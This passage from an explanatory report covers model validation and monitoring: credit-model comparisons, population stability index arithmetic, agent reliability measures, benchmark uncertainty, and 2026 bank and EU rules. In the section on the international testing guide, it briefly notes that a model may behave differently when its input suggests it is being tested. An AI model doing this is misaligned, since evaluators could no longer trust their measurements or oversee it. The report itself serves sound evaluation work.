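The validator trains a simpler model on the same data and compares it with the original to see whether it performs better. Sudjianto and Zhang recommend comparing a model with both simpler and more complex ones. Extra complexity should bring a clear gain, and a simple model that performs about as well is easier to explain and check.

In the Taiwan data, the neural network's AUC on new customers is 0.020 higher than the linear model's and 0.013 lower than XGBoost's. This gives some reason to prefer it to the linear model, but little reason to prefer it to XGBoost. The comparison should also include the other tests, since two models with similar AUCs can perform differently on their worst segment or under noise.

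A good simple model need not be a straight line. Sudjianto and Zhang describe models that add up separate effects for each input and for some pairs of inputs:

prediction = constant + sum of g(one input) + sum of h(two inputs)

Training fits each g and h to the data as a curve or surface, which a validator can plot. A plot might show that predicted risk falls as missed payments rise, which would suggest a fault in the data or a misleading cue. The same fault would be harder to find in a neural network that mixes all its inputs.

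However, if both models learned from the same data, they may depend on the same misleading cue, and comparing their scores will not reveal it. The comparison also doesn't show whether parameter count caused a failure, because a linear model differs from a neural network in much more than size. To test that, the validator would have to run the tests on narrower versions of the same network. If those versions fail in the same way, reducing the number of parameters is unlikely to fix the problem.

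### Monitoring a model in use

Once a model is in use, the bank continues to check it against new customers. The true outcomes take time to arrive, so early checks often look only at whether the inputs have changed. A common measure is the population stability index. The bank sorts customers into bins by an input such as income, and compares each bin's original share p with its current share q:

PSI = sum over all bins of (q − p) × ln(q/p)

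The index is 0 if no share has changed. No term can be negative, because q − p and ln(q/p) always have the same sign. In this example, the bank originally divided its customers into four equal groups by income, and customers with higher incomes have since become more common:

| Income group | Original share | Current share | Contribution to the index | Model's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 25% | 10% | 0.137 | 12% |
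| Second | 25% | 20% | 0.011 | 8% |
| Third | 25% | 30% | 0.009 | 6% |
| Highest | 25% | 40% | 0.071 | 4% |

The index is about 0.23, but the model's overall error has fallen from 7.5% to 6.2%, because the customers who have become more common are the ones it judges more accurately. If the shares had changed to 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% instead, the index would be the same but the error would have risen to 8.8%. The index measures only how much the mix has changed, and a large change may be in an input that the model hardly uses. The model may also become less accurate even if the index is small, since customers with the same incomes may have started to default more often.

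The index also depends on how the bank chooses the bins. In one comparison by Prakash R and colleagues, a bin that held 0.02% of the first group was empty in the second, which made the index infinite. Sudjianto and Zhang treat the index as another name for the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a different measure that never exceeds 1. For the shares in the table, that divergence is about 0.03 (using natural logarithms), so an alarm threshold chosen for one measure would be wrong for the other.

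Once the bank knows which customers defaulted, it can check whether a rise in error comes from a change in inputs or from a concept shift. Sudjianto and Zhang propose matching each new customer with the most similar customers in the original test data, then comparing the model's errors on the two groups. Because the groups have similar inputs, a difference in their errors suggests that the relation between inputs and defaults has changed. If the errors are similar, the overall error probably rose because the new customers belong to types that the model always predicted poorly. The method is less reliable for customers who resemble nobody in the original data.

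The bank can also retrain the model on recent customers and compare the old and new versions on the same recent test set. A clear improvement suggests the old model is out of date. Some models update themselves continuously, but Sudjianto and Zhang warn that these can overfit to short-term noise.

### Testing language models and agents

A language model's inputs are text, so validators reword them instead of adding numerical noise. To check whether the model is recalling answers, they use matching sets of new questions. An AI agent, which uses a language model to take actions with software tools, needs further tests because a mistake can delete a file or refund the wrong customer. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes 12 measures, grouped under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

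For outcome consistency, the evaluator runs each task several times and calculates the share of successful runs, p:

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

Suppose two agents each succeed in 60% of runs on ten tasks. One always solves the same six tasks and never solves the other four, so it scores 1 for consistency. The other solves every task in three out of five runs, so it scores 0.04. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), from the same research group, explains that developers can target a fixed set of failures only if the agent fails on the same tasks each time. Other consistency measures compare the actions an agent takes, their order, and the time and money it spends.

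Robustness is an agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1. Rabanser and colleagues reworded the instructions, changed the names and formats of data, and made tools fail at random 20% of the time. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 60% scores 0.75, as does one whose accuracy falls from 40% to 30%, so validators need to report accuracy alongside robustness.

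Predictability compares the agent's stated confidence with its results. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them is well calibrated, but its confidence gives no clue as to which tasks it has failed. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measure how often an agent reports more confidence in a success than in a failure. A combined measure, the Brier score, covers both properties. With c for confidence, and y equal to 1 for success and 0 for failure, their version is:

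predictability = 1 − average of (c − y)²

To measure safety, Rabanser and colleagues use a language model to find broken rules in the record of each run and rate their severity. The safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of runs with violations and the average severity of those violations. They leave this score out of the overall reliability score because an average could hide a rare disaster.

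Researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks, running each task five times. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve web searches and files, and τ-bench simulates customer service. They used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Over that period, reliability improved much less than accuracy, rising moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Most agents performed well when tools failed or data formats changed, but many did worse when the same instruction was reworded.

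Calibration, robustness and safety generally improved with model size, but smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can approach a task in more ways. Another possible explanation is the formula, which gives an agent that always fails a task the maximum consistency score on it. The comparison also includes commercial models that differ in training, so it can't isolate the effect of parameter count.

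The study covers two benchmarks, with one set of supporting software for each, and its safety ratings depend on another language model's judgement. Errors in a benchmark also distort the results. On the full τ-bench, some agents looked overconfident because the answer key marked their correct solutions as wrong.

How reliable an agent needs to be depends on its use. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a 90% success rate with unpredictable failures may be good enough if a person checks the agent's work, but not if the agent acts alone.

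### A fixed benchmark and the questions it represents

Evaluators often report a single accuracy figure without saying whether it describes the benchmark's own questions or all questions of that kind. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) separate the two in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which the American standards institute NIST published in February as AI 800-3. They define benchmark accuracy as performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalised accuracy as performance on all potential questions similar to those in the benchmark.

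The best estimate of both may be the same number, but the uncertainty differs. Let n be the number of questions and K the number of times the model answers each one. Let W be the average variance of its results on a single question, and B the variance between questions in its chance of success. Then:

standard error for benchmark accuracy = √(W / nK)

standard error for generalised accuracy = √(B/n + W / nK)

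Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions. The model always answers half of them correctly and has a 60% chance of answering each of the others correctly. Its expected accuracy is 80%, the average variance within questions (W) is 0.12, and the variance between questions (B) is 0.04.

| Attempts per question | Standard error, benchmark accuracy | Standard error, generalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 points | 4.0 points |
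| 10 | 1.1 points | 2.3 points |
| 100 | 0.3 points | 2.0 points |

Repeated attempts can measure performance on these 100 questions almost exactly, but they can't reduce the standard error of generalised accuracy below 2 points, because a different set of 100 questions might have been easier or harder. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly in generalised accuracy, as NIST's *New Report* (2026), a summary of AI 800-3, points out.

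Keller and colleagues also show how to get more precise estimates from the same data with a generalised linear mixed model. This statistical model estimates each language model's ability and each question's difficulty together. In its simplest form, the log-odds of a right answer equal ability minus difficulty. For 22 language models on three benchmarks, the method gave narrower uncertainty ranges for generalised accuracy than simple averages did. The gain depends on extra assumptions about the data, which evaluators can partly check.

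The difficulty estimates can help evaluators find faulty questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard each question was for the language models. The method can also show differences between tasks with equal average scores. According to NIST, a group of models averaged about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, one on simple tables and one on logical fallacies. Their results varied more from question to question on the table task, and more between attempts at the same question on the logic task.

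Generalised accuracy still measures performance only on questions like those in the benchmark, so a model with a high score may generalise only shallowly, as can happen when it has been trained on reworded test questions.

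## What do regulators and measurement bodies ask of validators?

Regulators and measurement bodies mostly leave the choice of tests to validators. The European Union's AI Act legally requires systems it classes as high-risk to be robust, but it doesn't prescribe a test under changed conditions. The main American and international texts of 2026 create no such legal requirement, though several recommend or permit tests that could expose a failure in new conditions.

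### New guidance for American banks

On 17 April 2026, the three federal agencies that supervise American banks replaced their 2011 guidance on models. The agencies expect the new guidance, which the Federal Reserve published as *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026), to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. A bank's neural network for predicting credit-card defaults fits this definition, but simple spreadsheet arithmetic and fixed rules do not.

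The agencies say sound practice includes effective challenge, which means critical analysis by objective experts who can get a model changed. These experts need technical knowledge, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the bank for others to act on their findings. A validator who discovers that a model that predicts defaults relies on a misleading cue, but has no power to delay its launch, cannot provide effective challenge.

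Validation has three components. To assess conceptual soundness, validators examine the model's design, assumptions and choice of data. The agencies accept that theory may be of little practical use for some models, and suggest measures of interpretability or comparison with other models instead. In outcomes analysis, validators compare predictions with outcomes, such as predicted with actual defaults. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still performs as expected after changes in products, clients or market conditions. Validation generally comes before first use, but a bank with an urgent need may use a model before validating it if it takes precautions, such as limiting the model's use.

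The agencies write that a model's inherent risk rises with its complexity and the number of assumptions it needs, among other factors. They don't define complexity or mention the number of parameters. A validator who judged complexity by parameter count would rate Wilson's penalised fifteenth-degree polynomial as riskier than the second-degree one, even though the fifteenth-degree polynomial predicted at least as well.

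The agencies weigh a model's inherent risk together with its materiality, which depends on how much the bank relies on the model's output and for what purpose. They expect the rigour of testing to match both complexity and materiality, so a simple model that sets credit limits for millions of customers may need more testing than a complex one with little effect on the business.

In the passage on testing, the agencies write only that it "may include" out-of-sample tests, which use new customers, and out-of-time tests. The 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, was firmer and stated that testing should cover a variety of market conditions, including scenarios outside the range of ordinary expectations.

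SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. Skipping an out-of-time test therefore breaks no rule, but it could count against the bank if the model later causes serious problems.

The agencies advise banks to assess risk across all their models together, because models that share data, assumptions or methods can go wrong at the same time. For example, a bank might train separate models for credit cards, car loans and mortgages on records from the same years of low unemployment. Each model might pass its own validation, but the distribution shift caused by a recession could then make all three underestimate defaults.

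### Language models and agents in banks

The agencies left generative AI (models that produce text or other content) and agentic AI out of SR 26-2, saying that both are new and changing quickly. The same day, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies would issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". In June, CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* still described the request as planned, and the agencies do not appear to have issued it by the end of November. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* describes a separate request from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which mentions agentic AI but is about examinations of banks' information technology.

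On 4 November, the OCC issued its own framework, *Super Intelligence* (2026), which takes its title from the American government's new term for AI. No other federal bank regulator had yet published a framework specific to AI, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026). The OCC's framework is written for examiners and mostly lists what a bank "may" or "could" do. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it.

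In the framework, OCC (2026) suggests classifying risk by the possible consequences of failure, the authority a bank gives the system, and the degree of human oversight. It gives technical sophistication less weight than SR 26-2 gives complexity. A simple rules-based agent that can start payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts. Under this approach, a bank would not test a language model more heavily just because it had more parameters.

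As Steptoe points out, the OCC also recognises that a single validation may not be enough for a system whose outputs vary or whose behaviour changes after an update. If a supplier alters its model in March, the bank's January validation describes a model it no longer uses. The framework therefore lets banks adapt how often they check a model and how independent those checks are. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) adds that monitoring may cover not only average performance but also rare events that could cause serious harm.

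In practice, examiners have concentrated on whether banks can control their AI agents. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reports that the three agencies have been asking banks what limits they place on agents, whether they can audit an agent's decisions, and how they would shut one down. The answers matter if a model fails, but they don't show whether it will stay accurate when its inputs change.

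### Robustness as a legal duty in the European Union

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to high-risk AI systems. Some are high-risk because of their use, such as systems that assess people's creditworthiness, select job applicants or mark students' work. Others are safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices. A system built on a large language model falls under Article 15 if its intended use is high-risk, but a model's size alone doesn't make the article apply.

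The provider must design such a system to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout its life. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies within it or in its surroundings. Where appropriate, providers must guard against attacks, including adversarial examples and tampering with the training data. For systems that keep learning in use, they must limit the risk that biased outputs become later training data.

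Article 15 sets no minimum score and names no test for distribution shift. However, Article 9 requires the provider to test the system before selling it, against metrics and thresholds set in advance, to ensure that it performs consistently for its intended purpose. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect the expected accuracy and robustness. To describe how a recession would affect a credit-scoring model, the provider would almost certainly need to examine records from an earlier recession or simulate one, but the Act does not specify a method.

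Article 10 addresses the same problem by requiring that the data reflect the geographical, behavioural and other features of the setting where the system will operate, as far as the system's purpose requires. The experiments on CLIP's training data support this approach.

These duties do not apply yet. Parliament and the member states postponed them in an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products, instead of August 2026 and August 2027, respectively.

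Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. The European Commission had asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to turn the Act's general duties into detailed specifications, including one on accuracy and robustness. The two bodies missed their first deadline, in 2025, and had not finished when the Commission proposed the postponement that November. Once the Commission has listed a standard in the EU's official journal, a provider that follows it is legally presumed to comply. Without the standards, each provider has to justify its own view of what level of robustness is appropriate.

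### Advice on testing language models

NIST has drafted voluntary guidance on automatically scored tests. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced the draft, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The draft covers how to choose benchmarks, run them and report the results, and NIST acknowledges that such tests cannot meet every evaluation objective. No final version appears to have followed, and an international guide from July 2026 still refers readers to the draft.

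That guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It builds on the NIST draft and is meant for evaluators who are independent of the developers and use existing benchmarks.

On contamination, the network warns that a model trained on a benchmark's questions, or even just their format, may score higher than it would on unseen data. It suggests keeping questions or answers private, and disabling internet access during a test unless the task needs it, since models may search for the answers. Evaluators who buy access to a commercial model usually can't inspect its training data, so it is easier for them to reduce the risk of contamination than to rule it out.

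The network recommends defining in advance exactly what a benchmark measures and what it leaves out, to limit claims that go beyond the test. It also adopts the NIST draft's principle of external validity, which means that test results should hold in real use. An evaluator testing a model for customer service should, as far as is practical, use prompts, conversations and tasks like those customers will bring. A model may also behave differently when something in its input suggests that it is being tested, which threatens external validity.

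The most specific advice concerns tuning. Evaluators often adjust prompts and settings to get a model's best performance. If they then report results on the questions they used for tuning, the score will be too high. The network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It recommends setting aside 2 to 5 questions for exploration and, as a starting point, 70 to 80% of the benchmark for tuning. It says evaluators should look at the remaining 20 to 30% only for the final score.

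This split makes the final score less precise on small benchmarks. For a model with a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error on 200 questions is 2.8 percentage points. If the evaluator uses 150 of them for tuning, the final score comes from the other 50, and its standard error is 5.7 points. The network adds that the absolute number of tuning questions matters more than the percentage, so evaluators with a very large benchmark can keep a bigger share for the final score.

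The split also can't detect contamination or distribution shift, because both parts come from the same benchmark. An evaluator who split MuSR this way would have missed the inflated scores that Spiesberger and colleagues produced.

The network's guide leaves out several kinds of evaluation, including attacks on a model's safeguards, tests of agents, assessments that need specialist expertise, open-world evaluations, and studies of how a model tends to behave or how much it helps its users. It also excludes the design of new benchmarks and the interpretation of results. An evaluator who wants to know whether a good score will hold in another setting therefore has to look elsewhere for much of the answer.

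### Scores on data that developers never see

NIST has also begun to run tests itself. Its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), launched in July 2026, scores models on test sets that developers never see. Researchers and other organisations supply original data and a task, and developers volunteer their models. NIST runs every model on the same data with the same metrics, and plans to publish the scores with measures of uncertainty.

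The first three tasks involve quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomics data and events in videos. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that the initial focus is on vision language models, which take images and text as input. NIST's (2026) overview of the programme reports results from only one model at launch, so models could not yet be compared. NIST plans to add a few tests and models at first and eventually offer hundreds of tasks.

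Sequestered data protects against leaked questions, but a low score may still be due to the difficulty of the task, or to a model that is good at similar tasks losing accuracy on this source of data. To tell these apart, an evaluator needs a second score on familiar data of equal difficulty, as Zhang and colleagues had for school arithmetic. Repeated submissions could also lead to overfitting, as may have happened with ARC-AGI-1.

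In its *FAQs*, NIST warns users not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks, because AITE has so few datasets. NIST thinks some generalisation might become possible in some circumstances with many more datasets.

### Which texts require a test under changed conditions?

None of the texts explicitly requires a validator to change the conditions and measure the model again. They differ in how close they come:

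| Text | Legal force | Treatment of changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 | Guidance with no enforceable standards | Permits out-of-time tests and describes monitoring for change |
| OCC framework for AI | Considerations for examiners | Permits banks to adapt their testing and monitoring |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Binding on high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 | Requires robustness but names no test |
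| NIST AI 800-2 | Voluntary draft | Recommends tests that resemble real use |
| International network's guide | Voluntary advice | Recommends tests that resemble real use |
| AITE | Voluntary programme | Supplies unseen data but no matched test of a shift |

A test can resemble real use without testing the model under changed conditions. For example, a model could pass a test built from this year's customer enquiries and still fail next year, after the company changes its products. To check for that, an evaluator would have to alter the enquiries deliberately or wait for new ones.

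The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to a requirement for large language models. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate external validity. But developers choose whether to sign the code, the chapter covers only the most capable models, and a developer could argue for external validity without testing a model under deliberately changed conditions.

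For an American bank, a firm requirement is more likely to come from its own rules. SR 26-2 leaves each bank to set its policies on model risk, and a bank could bar a default model from use until validators have tested it on data from a past recession.
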